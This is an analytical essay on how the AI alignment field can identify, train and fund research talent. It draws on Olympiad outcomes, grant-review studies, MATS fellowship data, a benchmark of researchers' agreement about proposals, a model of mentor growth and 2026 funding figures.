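If 10,000 people apply and selection scores have a correlation of 0.3 with ability, a programme that takes the top 100 scorers will find about six of the 100 most able applicants and reject the other 94. If it takes 2,000, it will find about 48. Narrow selection still finds more of them per place, about one in 17, compared with one in 45 for the extra 1,900 places. Whether the extra places are worth funding depends on their cost and on how much more an outlier contributes than other people.

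Several weak tests can add up to a fairly good one if their errors differ. The average of four judgments with independent errors, each with a correlation of 0.3 with later performance, has a correlation of about 0.53. Four interviewers who are all impressed by the same confident manner will do much worse.

### Mathematical Olympiad contestants

The strongest evidence that people can spot research talent early comes from mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people whose last International Mathematical Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends up to six teenagers to attempt six problems worth 42 points in total. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11.

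Each extra point scored at the International Mathematical Olympiad was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement best. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading mathematics departments. That ratio is based on very few people, since only roughly nine contestants (about 0.2%) won a Fields Medal. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang extend the approach to Olympiads in other sciences and also find that medals are a powerful early signal of later achievement.

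International Mathematical Olympiad scores are much better at identifying a promising group than at picking out individuals within it. Scores have a correlation of roughly 0.27 with earning a doctorate, though a doctorate depends on interest as well as ability. Only about four in ten gold medallists earned one in mathematics. A high score may also itself help a career, by building confidence or making it easier to get into a better university, and Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that they can't test this directly.

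Agarwal and Gaule also compared contestants with the same score from rich and poor countries. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate, and about half as likely to earn one from a leading department. They published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations. They were no more likely to have gone into other academic subjects or into industry jobs that the researchers could find online. If contestants from all poorer countries had produced as much as those from rich ones, the whole group would have written about 10% more papers and received 17% more citations.

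Different preferences, worse universities or the need for a well-paid job could explain the gap. Harder training may also have raised some scores above what people of the same ability would otherwise earn. Whatever the cause, a high score in a well-known international competition was not enough to get these people into research. Their talent had already been identified, so the shortage in their case was in field capacity.

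The competition also misses gifted people. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. Agarwal and Gaule think many gifted children in poorer countries never get the chance to excel as teenagers.

Alignment has no test equivalent to the mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems have known solutions that a teenager can find in a few hours, while alignment researchers often have to decide what the problem is. Olympiad results are probably a better guide to who could prove the theorems in logical induction than to who would have noticed emergent misalignment.

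### Why studies of grant review disagree

Grant reviewers have more information than a test score, since they see a detailed plan and the applicant's earlier work, but researchers disagree about how well reviewers can predict results. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better review scores led to more publications, citations and patents, even after detailed controls for differences between investigators. The reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals beyond the applicants' reputations.

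A year later, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants in these data that scored in the best 20%, about the range in which the agency decides what to fund. The review scores would rank a more productive grant above a less productive one only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. An earlier study of 1,492 grants for heart, lung and blood research had found no correlation between score and productivity.

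These findings are compatible. With 130,000 grants, even a weak relationship will be statistically clear. Reviewers can also separate very strong applications from the rest, as the 2016 paper notes, but still be unable to rank the strong ones. A funder can therefore trust reviewers to reject weak proposals, but not to choose between the tenth-best and the fifteenth-best.

Studies that include only successful applicants also understate how well selection works. In professional basketball, height has little to do with pay, but only because nearly all the players are tall. A commenter gave this example in a discussion of *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, in which the organisers of a student fellowship on effective altruism reported no correlation between applicants' interview scores and their later involvement. The groups were so small that, in one of them, the true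 correlation could have been anywhere from −0.37 to 0.69.

The distortion can be large. If a test correlates at 0.3 with ability among all applicants, it will correlate at only about 0.15 among the top fifth of scorers. To see how well a test works, researchers need to know what became of the people it rejected.

### What fellowships know about their applicants

The most detailed data on choosing alignment researchers come from MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. In earlier years, applicants took a commercial coding test. Admitted applicants scored higher than rejected ones in 70 to 78% of pairwise comparisons. But among those admitted, the scores had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated their work in any of the three groups of fellows that MATS checked.

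In its analysis, MATS recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but someone who gets in despite a poor coding score probably has other strengths, which would hide the value of coding ability among the people admitted.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well everything in the application, including education, experience and, in later groups, reviewers' scores, predicts mentors' ratings. Together, these features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three groups, equivalent to correlations of 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. Each group had fewer than 70 people, and fitting several features to so few people exaggerates how well they predict. Leaving out rejected applicants probably makes them look less predictive. The analysis concludes that applications can help identify people who are unlikely to succeed,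 but that ranking the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of ability. Mentors scored fellows separately on qualities such as technical skill and knowledge of AI safety, but the scores mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that mentors were rating their general impression of each fellow. A fellow may also do badly because of a poor project or a mentor who doesn't suit them. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that predictions of whether fellows would later publish were somewhat better, and that in the later groups the best predictor was whether they had published before. But selecting on past publications would favour people who have already had a chance to do research.

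MATS also tried to test research taste directly, with a structured exercise in which almost 400 applicants judged an imaginary research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors shortlisted 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations, but only 12% of those whose answers fell below them. Scores on the exercise had almost no correlation with the main application score (0.03), so it may measure something the rest of the process misses. But the shortlisting rates show only whom mentors wanted, and nobody yet knows which applicants will do good research. The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as well on average as the top group, so the exercise may be hard to run fairly in future.

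MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that the number of applicants rose from 878 to 2,210 over three rounds. If a wider search finds better people, the 2026 fellows should be stronger than earlier fellows, but MATS had no ratings for them when it did the analysis. Mentors' average ratings of fellows in the four previous groups stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Mentors may rate fellows relative to one another, in which case the average would stay the same even if everyone improved.

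### The people programmes turned away

None of this shows what happened to the people who didn't get in. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 programmes for any published follow-up of rejected applicants and found none. According to Thomas-Walters, every programme turns down most of its applicants, gives them numerical scores and keeps their contact details. A programme could therefore look up where the people just below its cutoff now work, without changing its admissions process. ML4Good, which runs training camps and was not among the 17, replied that it would try to include such a comparison for its next group.

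In 2026, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants to MATS said they had applied before. They did better than first-time applicants, mainly because they passed the early stages more often. But people who reapply are probably more determined than those who give up, and the application form had no question about when they had applied before or how far they had got.

Following up people near the cutoff would still provide little evidence about outliers. One commenter with experience at ML4Good said the 15th-ranked applicant is probably much like the 16th, but the camps exist mainly for the best three people in each group. The organisers don't know in advance who those three will be, which is one reason they take 15. But the commenter couldn't remember anyone from the bottom tenth of the admitted group who ended up in the top tenth. This is only one person's memory, but it fits the evidence from grant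 review that selectors are better at distinguishing clear extremes than candidates of similar quality.

Thomas-Walters reports less encouraging results from a senior researcher who rated how promising 60 junior AI safety researchers were, then later rated them again in light of what they had done. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, so many ratings changed by more than a point. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". We can't turn these figures into a correlation without knowing how widely the first ratings varied. The same person made both sets of ratings and may have been reluctant to admit large mistakes.

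Some well-known researchers had discouraging starts. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Lawrence Chan recalls a workshop organiser telling him in 2015 that he probably wasn't good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI later turned him down twice for internships without an interview. He had avoided science subjects at school and never entered an Olympiad, but went on to work at Redwood Research and ARC. Beth Barnes, who later led ARC's work on testing models, got no interviews for the internships she applied for at big technology companies, and twice nearly lost a job.

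These stories show that selectors make serious mistakes, but not how often, because people who gave up after a rejection rarely write about it. Chan gives several reasons to expect selection to be noisy. Reviewers may spend only ten minutes on an application, and almost everyone's first research ideas are poor, so research taste is especially hard to judge in a beginner.

### Whether researchers agree about good ideas

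If experienced researchers can recognise exceptional work, they should at least agree about which ideas are better. Baig and colleagues tested this while building the TASTE benchmark for AI models. They began with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new ones. After filtering, the team had 45 questions with three proposals each.

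Ten alignment researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Which judgments | Agreement with other researchers |
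|---|---|
| All judgments before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| All judgments after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final benchmark of 92 pairs | 77% |

At first, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. In a rough model where each score reflects a proposal's real quality plus an independent error, this implies a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores, and about 0.3 between each researcher's scores and real quality. Confident judgments after discussion would have a correlation of about 0.7 with quality. Based on the earlier table, a test with a correlation of 0.3 misses almost all of the top 1%, while one with a correlation of 0.7 finds perhaps a quarter to a third of them.

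The second figure is less reliable because it covers only 65 comparisons. Discussion didn't help overall, only when the researchers were confident afterwards. Someone who knows when to trust their own judgment may be a useful selector even if their average judgment is poor, but a programme has to decide on every applicant, including those nobody feels sure about.

The 77% figure covers only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, so it measures how often researchers agree when one of them sees a clear difference. It is an estimate because the team often had to combine scores from two different people. The weakest AI model agreed with the researchers on only about 41% of these pairs. Fable 5, the best model, reached 60% at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Swapping the order of the proposals could change a model's estimate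 by as much as 25 percentage points, and the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question.

Recordings of the discussions help explain why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another cause, in 23% of cases, was different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. More care could prevent the first two kinds of disagreement but not the last two, which resemble the split between the research programmes that Soares described.

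The study by Baig and colleagues is limited evidence about spotting talent. The ten researchers judged proposals, not people, and someone with one weak proposal may have a better one next month. They had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, so they were not the senior figures who usually choose agenda-setters. Each had 90 minutes for about 15 proposals, or about six minutes per proposal, and one reader objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. All the proposals came from the same model and may have been so similar in quality that even excellent judges would have struggled to rank them.

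Nobody has carried out the proposals and compared the results, so agreement is the only measure of success. Agreement may be a poor measure of exceptional ideas, since a result like emergent misalignment can surprise even researchers in the field, and a panel that rewards it could easily turn down somebody like Ben.

### Elite recruitment or a wide trial

Richard Ngo used to suspect that the people who worried about AI early on had been lucky, but he now thinks they were simply good. He says he no longer wants to recruit many people and hope that something comes of it. He wants to aim outreach at the very best people without softening the message. In his experience, the field's best thinkers are still disproportionately those who joined at the start, and people who need a gentler message or social proof seldom think clearly about the subject.

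Some replies supported him. One person said none of the researchers they most respected had needed outreach to get involved. Another had hosted about eight retreats for around 60 people and thought only two of them understood the core ideas of alignment. But the host drew a different conclusion about recruitment. Because finding the best people is expensive and error-prone, the host wanted clear explanations to circulate widely, so that able people nobody had picked out could come across them.

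Ngo's argument is stronger on how unequal researchers are than on how to find the next good ones. He judges the early figures with well over a decade of hindsight, and admits that he knows less about people who joined in the last five years or so. He also suggests that the founders may seem unusually insightful because everybody else works within ideas they set up, a form of cumulative advantage. His proposed filter would also have excluded him, because he says he needed a lot of social proof before joining the field.

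Some evidence suggests that chance meetings also brought in some of the early researchers. According to one reply, about a dozen people who attended the same university college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from the university's other colleges. Friends probably persuaded each other, and similar people elsewhere probably never heard the arguments, since ability is unlikely to have been that concentrated in one college.

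The opposing view is that people can find out whether they are good at alignment research only by trying it. One advocate argued that most ambitious people early in their careers should spend a few months on it if they had any chance of being very good, because the best careers do so much more good than the rest. The advocate's main doubt was that only a few "super-geniuses" might matter. In that case, even someone in the 99th percentile would be useless, and the super-geniuses would probably already know who they were, for instance from an Olympiad medal. But the advocate thought it likely enough that people below that level could help, and suspected that some very able people didn't know how good they were.

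The Olympiad data support that last point, since most of the world's teenagers have little chance of winning a medal whatever their ability. In May 2023 the advocate withdrew the overall recommendation after coming to think that AI policy was more tractable than expected and alignment research less tractable. The advocate stood by much of the reasoning about trying things out and still made an exception for people with outlier talent for alignment, though that exception helps only people who can tell they qualify.

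A trial of a few months' research should reveal more about someone than an application, because a supervisor can watch them choose a problem, get stuck and change their mind. It also takes far more resources, mostly experienced researchers' time. Programmes therefore screen applicants first, and even an accurate trial can't identify the people this screening rejects. If the screening has a correlation of 0.3 with ability and lets through the top-scoring fifth, 52 of the 100 ablest applicants never reach the trial.

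## Training, mentors and the spread of funding

To try out many people, a field needs someone to supervise each of them. Supervision stays scarce after the trial because a promising newcomer usually has to work alongside experienced researchers for much longer than a few months before leading projects alone.

### From a first course to independent research

Newcomers often start with an online course, such as those run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Many then do a part-time project with a mentor, through a programme such as SPAR or AI Safety Camp, or attend a bootcamp such as ARENA to improve their machine-learning skills. The next step is a full-time fellowship of about three months, followed by a job or a grant. People often repeat a step. Of 647 alumni of nine AI safety fellowships, 139 had done more than one.

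*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes how Marius Hobbhahn came to found Apollo Research, about eight years after someone handed him a book about superintelligent AI in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning up to the PhD, began safety research on the side in 2022 with a personal grant, and paused the PhD in early 2023 to join MATS. There he had time to develop an agenda on testing models for deception, and found people to work on it with him. He founded Apollo that year and says it would not exist without MATS.

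MATS, the largest of these fellowships, had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. Each fellow has a mentor and a research manager who holds regular check-ins, comments on plans and helps with stalled projects. Fellows who do well can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of applicants are accepted, according to MATS's *Winter 2024*.

Mentors see only a minority of the applications. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 reached the stage where mentors chose among them. Most of the others were eliminated based on scores that language models gave their applications. Mentors ranked 189 people, and 126 (5.7% of all applicants) received offers.

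In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. Since then the number of mentors has grown fivefold, while the number of fellows has only about doubled. Some mentors now supervise projects jointly, and all of them may be giving less time than the earlier group did. The number of willing mentors is therefore a poor guide to how many people they can train. MATS has also expanded by running three fellowships a year instead of two.

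Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, says each additional fellow costs $40,800. Much of that goes directly to the fellow. In summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing power, plus housing, meals and travel. Kidd also reports that 80% of fellows who took part before 2025 work on AI safety, and that 10% have founded an organisation or team in the field.

At that rate, MATS spends about $51,000 for each alumnus who ends up in AI safety. The cost of each *extra* person in the field must be higher, because people who beat 94% of the other applicants are quite likely to have entered the field anyway. If 60 of every 100 fellows would have worked on AI safety without MATS (an invented figure), the programme adds 20 people per 100, at about $204,000 each. Nobody knows the real figure, because no programme has published a follow-up of the people it rejected. Neither cost includes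 the mentors' time. But a fellow who would have joined the field anyway may join sooner or do better work because of MATS.

MATS alumni report gaining credentials and contacts as well as skills. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 respondents said it had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 said it had given them professional connections and 21 said it had led to a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni. Still, a good part of the benefit seems to come from helping employers recognise able people, which adds less to the field than making people more able.

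### Who organisations want to hire

In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including researchers, leaders of organisations and funders, about who the field needed. It sorted researchers into three rough types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, usually within an existing line of work. Connectors link theory with experiment and open new lines of work, so they are close to agenda-setters. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

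Demand was mostly for Iterators. The big AI companies wanted people to run their backlog of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff had begun to need Amplifiers even more, to manage the Iterators. Hardly any organisations wanted to hire Connectors, because a typical small organisation already had one as its founder and existed to pursue that person's ideas. Many interviewees asked for roughly 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers and one or two Connectors.

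One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious limitation of the interviews, because a hiring manager can report a shortage of people for the organisation's own agenda but has no vacancy for someone like Ben, whose question nobody else is asking. The interviews are therefore good evidence that adding people would help existing projects, but almost no evidence about the value of new ones.

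In late 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations reported a shortage of senior people able to supervise others. Even when an organisation had money to hire, each senior researcher could take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision fell. Employers had therefore become extremely selective and looked for people who could work almost alone from the start, mostly those with experience. A few large organisations had enough supervisors but were constrained by internal limits on headcount.

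A strong recommendation from someone the employer knew and trusted helped a candidate most. Academic references carried little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant". This reliance on trusted recommendations helps explain why MATS alumni value their mentors' references, and it puts able people from outside the field at a disadvantage.

Employers disagreed about how long a trial should last. Some found three months too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted trials of four weeks, which would let them see four or five times as many people. Four weeks may be enough to see whether someone fits a particular team, but probably not whether they can set their own direction.

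Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. Such forecasts have little track record. Interviewees in the 2024 study made conflicting predictions about future needs, and MATS has not formally checked how accurate that study was. Both studies also rely on impressions from small samples that MATS chose, and MATS has an interest in finding that the field needs more training. The reported shortage of supervisors is still plausible, because organisations had little to gain from inventing it.

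### How fast mentors can multiply

A simple model shows why this shortage matters so much. Suppose a field has 100 mentors, each with three juniors, and a third of the juniors become mentors after four years. The 300 juniors then produce 100 new mentors, and the total doubles to 200. More generally, if M is the number of mentors now:

mentors after four years = M × (1 + j × p − d)

Here j is the number of juniors per mentor, p is the share of juniors who become mentors, and d is the share of existing mentors who leave.

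| Assumptions | Growth over four years | Mentors after 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Three juniors each, one in three becomes a mentor | 2 times | 800 |
| The same, but a quarter of mentors leave every four years | 1.75 times | 536 |
| Six juniors each, one in six becomes a mentor | 2 times | 800 |
| Six juniors each, one in ten becomes a mentor | 1.6 times | 410 |
| Three juniors each, one in three becomes a mentor after only three years | 2.5 times | 1,600 |

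If each mentor takes six juniors instead of three and the share who become mentors falls by half, the field trains twice as many people but gains no extra mentors. If the share falls further, to one in ten, the field looks healthier at first because it has 300 more juniors, but after 12 years it has about half as many mentors as it would have had. Poor training can also compound, because people who learned little have less to teach. If the share falls from a third to a quarter and then a fifth in successive generations, the field has 560 mentors after 12 years instead of 800.

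The number of researchers can grow for a long time before anyone notices a shortage of mentors. McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers doubled in three years. If that growth continued while the number of mentors doubled every four years, after 12 years there would be 16 times as many researchers but only eight times as many mentors, so each mentor would have twice as many researchers to supervise.

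In the model, if one of the original 100 mentors leaves at the start and nobody takes on their juniors, the field has eight fewer mentors after 12 years. Individuals can therefore matter a great deal to the growth of field capacity even if none of their own papers is hard to replace. Something similar happened in Nazi Germany, where the dismissal of professors hurt their doctoral students much more than it hurt the professors' colleagues. But a good mentor doesn't have to be a rare genius. Mentors are scarce partly because few people have been in the field long enough, and this part of the shortage shrinks as the field ages.

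The field can also get mentors from elsewhere, which the model doesn't include. Universities already employ many professors who can supervise machine learning research, and most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from people with no tracked link to the safety organisations. A professor who moves one project in three to alignment may bring several PhD students, who will each be supervised for years. Good managers help too, and one of the people behind the 2024 interviews estimated that each additional manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Professors and managers help less with agenda-setting, where newcomers need someone who can tell them early that an idea won't work.

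### The case for capacity-building and its critics

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its capacity-building team, which funds courses, fellowships, student groups and events, gave away over $150 million in 2025. A member of that team argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many new recruits at organisations such as Redwood and Apollo would do more good by starting or joining projects that bring in other people.

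The argument is that someone who persuades one equally able friend to spend a career on alignment roughly doubles their own lifetime contribution, perhaps with a few weeks of work. To find out whether such persuasion works, the team surveyed 329 people in 2023 who worked on global catastrophic risks, including AI, or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. A quarter named a university group, and 20% named 80,000 Hours.

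These numbers are probably too high. The funder ran the survey and found some of the respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, as the team member acknowledges. The survey also mainly covered people who had entered the field or were close to it, so it can't show how many others went to the same events and did something else.

The larger problem is that someone can influence a person's career without changing where that person ends up. A recruiter's contribution, like a discoverer's, depends on how much later, if at all, the same thing would have happened without them. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, guesses that her friends at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Suppose a researcher gives up one year of research to run workshops that bring in three equally able people, who each work for ten years. If none of them would otherwise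 have joined, the field gains 30 researcher-years for the one it gave up. If all three would have joined six months later anyway, it gains only one and a half.

The multiplier also depends on recruits finding somewhere to work. When a fellowship has 126 places and 2,203 applicants, an extra applicant who gets in takes a place from someone else, and the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. Soviet émigrés similarly displaced some American mathematicians. The case for capacity-building therefore seems much stronger for projects that increase supervision than for those that attract more applicants. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood agrees that capacity-building deserves more effort, but wants active researchers to do more of it alongside their research. These researchers are best able to teach, but they also have the least time to spare.

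Some critics think the training programmes produce too many researchers and too few of everyone else. One counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and knew of only three for people who didn't want to do research, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. Future managers and policy specialists therefore often have to enter the field by competing as researchers, and many who would have been good at those jobs give up. One experienced hiring manager replied that a researcher can learn to manage people adequately on the job, but a manager without technical training can't easily learn to judge which research matters. That seems right for people who lead research teams, but less so for those who work in recruitment, operations or dealing with government.

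A more serious criticism is that trainees may end up making AI more capable. In one analysis of MATS alumni, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% were researching it independently, while 1.4% were working on capabilities. In later career data, one alumnus worked in capabilities for every eight in safety, which is considerably worse but still favourable.

Defenders point out that safety is the smaller field, so each person makes more difference there. In an example from the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme sends 500 graduates to each. The capabilities workforce grows by 5% and the safety workforce by 50%. This could still be a bad trade if alignment needs a lot of serial work. In Soares's invented example, dangerous AI is 26 years away and some of the alignment work takes 25 years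 however many people do it. If 5% more people made capabilities research 5% faster, AI would arrive in 24.8 years, before the alignment work was finished. The ratio of graduates entering safety to those entering capabilities is much better in MATS's own data, so the danger is correspondingly smaller.

Another critic goes further and counts DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as products of early efforts to get people to worry about AI, which would probably mean capacity-building has been harmful so far. The Coefficient Giving team member replies that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies should also credit them with the whole movement now working on the risks, and thinks the world would be worse off without that movement. No natural experiment can settle the question, but it matters less for decisions today because AI companies now attract so many people and so much money that a fellowship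 can hardly change how fast they grow.

### Large grants or many small ones

Research output is so unequal that concentrating funding on the most productive people can seem the obvious choice. Diana Hicks and Sylvan Katz argued in 2011 that funders are reluctant to distribute money as unequally as scientists perform, and that this holds back the very best scientists.

But a funder who wants the most research for its money should look at what each person would do with the next dollar, not at what they have produced so far. If another dollar would achieve more with Dan than with Clara, the funder should move a dollar from Clara to Dan, and keep doing so until the next dollar would achieve the same with either. Economists call this equalising marginal returns.

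Suppose each researcher's output rises with the square root of their funding. Clara has $1 million and writes 20 papers, while Dan has $100,000 and writes five. Another $100,000 would produce about one more paper from Clara or two more from Dan. They would write the most papers in total if Clara had about $680,000 of their combined $1.1 million and Dan had about $420,000, which would raise the total from 25 papers to 26.7. Clara would still get more because she would write more than Dan with the same budget, but most of the difference in their output came from the difference in their funding.

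Concentrating funding makes sense when larger grants achieve more per dollar. A theorist may need only a salary, but an experimental team may achieve nothing until it can afford enough chips and engineers. Funders also need to consider what would have happened without their money. A dollar that brings one researcher's paper forward by a month is worth less than a dollar that brings another's forward by five years.

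Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, tried to measure the returns. They followed 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who had won grants in 2002, and fitted this curve to each group:

impact = a × funding^b

If b is below 1, doubling a grant less than doubles the impact, and two small grants should achieve more than one large one. For the number of papers, b was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.39 in ecology and 0.84 in chemistry, so a grant twice as large was associated with 32%, 31% and 79% more papers, respectively. For the number of very highly cited papers, b was only 0.22 to 0.43. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers on any measure.

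Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher who had twice the average funding with two who each had the average. The well-funded researcher's most cited paper received 14% fewer citations than the pair's most cited paper. The pair also produced 20% more papers that were highly cited. Funding two people gives a funder two chances at a big success, which matters a lot when success is hard to predict.

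These researchers didn't receive their grants at random. Reviewers presumably gave more to people they thought were better, which would make large grants look more effective than they are. The study could also understate their effectiveness, since some research costs more, and Fortin and Currie had no data on several other sources of money. For citations in chemistry, b was 1.14, too uncertain to distinguish from 1, so that result favours neither policy. Fortin and Currie also didn't count the training of students, which is a large omission for a field short of mentors. They think training probably does rise in proportion to funding.

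Other studies mostly point the same way. In 2020, Kaare Aagaard, Alexander Kladakis and Mathias Nielsen screened 3,567 articles on the subject and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments favoured spreading money more widely, and many of the empirical studies found that returns level off or diminish as grants grow. Research groups do seem to have a minimum useful size. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* describes a threshold of about five to eight people, with no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient. Grants have still been growing. *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* reports that the average grant in the largest programme of China's main science funder quadrupled between 2001 and 2020.

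A grant's length and the freedom it gives researchers may matter as much as its size. In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed in the 1990s with 393 similar scientists who had won early-career prizes. At the time, the institute appointed people for five years at a time, let them change direction and was lenient about early failure, while government grants usually paid for a particular project over a shorter period. The comparison suggested that the institute's scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, as would be expected if they took more risks.

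The Howard Hughes scientists had more money and prestige as well as more freedom, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. Both groups were already outstanding, so the result is good evidence for giving proven researchers long and flexible funding, but weak evidence about how to treat beginners.

Funding people instead of projects can also favour those whom reviewers already think of as leaders. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a Canadian funder that ran two kinds of competition. When reviewers focused on the scientist, 13.9% of men's applications succeeded, compared with 9.2% of women's. The success rates did not differ significantly when reviewers focused on the proposed research.

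### Who pays for alignment research in 2026

Hardly any of these studies involved grants as large as those some alignment groups now receive. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and training of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund, itself a small funder, compares Coefficient Giving with other funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The bulletin's figures cover all of AI safety, many are estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

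| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
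| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |

Coefficient Giving's share of the total would fall from about 72% to 54% if every forecast came true. But the forecasts are shaky, partly because the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its safety grants by November 2026. The funders are also less independent of each other than they appear in the table. Moskovitz, whose money supports Coefficient Giving, also provides $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

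Philanthropic funding looks even more concentrated in published research. Of the safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, 120 credit Open Philanthropy and ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund, the next philanthropic funder. But those 120 are only about 5% of the safety papers, and universities, governments and companies must pay for most of the rest. Work that the conferences rarely publish, such as agenda-setting at small nonprofits, probably depends much more on a few donors, and a mistake by one funder could hold back a whole line of research.

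Grant sizes now vary enormously. BlueDot Impact has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each. Coefficient Giving has committed $160 million to one new organisation, Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop the debate proposal. Resolution's plan depends on increasing returns. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that academics and small nonprofits work too slowly to keep up with the AI companies, and that a critical mass of researchers with plenty of computing power could go faster. The Canadian grants were thousands of times smaller, so they can't be used to test this argument.

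A funder may also make large grants because it is short of staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually sit unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander found this hard to believe, since he could name five good organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that such groups may want other donors, have had a grant recently, fall below the funder's standard or be waiting to be assessed. Grantmakers also spend much of their time finding founders for projects that don't exist yet.

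If assessing a $100,000 grant takes even a tenth as long as assessing a $20 million one, a funder with too few staff will favour the large grant, even if the small one achieves more per dollar. One solution is to delegate small grants. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed BlueDot its programme for people changing careers. Manifund gives budgets to part-time "regrantors", who can fund whatever they like, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will achieve more than a professional's last $100,000. This applies the rule of equal marginal returns to grantmakers, and it is plausible because each of them knows researchers the others don't.

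Manifund's best example is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 and later merged with Resolution. Manifund values that early stake at $7.6 million, more than all its regranting has cost. But Manifund counts a large later grant as proof of good research, and it picked the example after seeing which groups succeeded. Timaeus is better evidence that a small grant can keep a team together until a large funder notices it.

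Resolution's funding totals $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Even successful hiring may not add much to the field at first. Nearly all experienced alignment researchers already have jobs, so other groups will lose the supervisors Resolution gains unless it recruits from outside the field or trains its own junior researchers.

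## How AI research agents change the need for people

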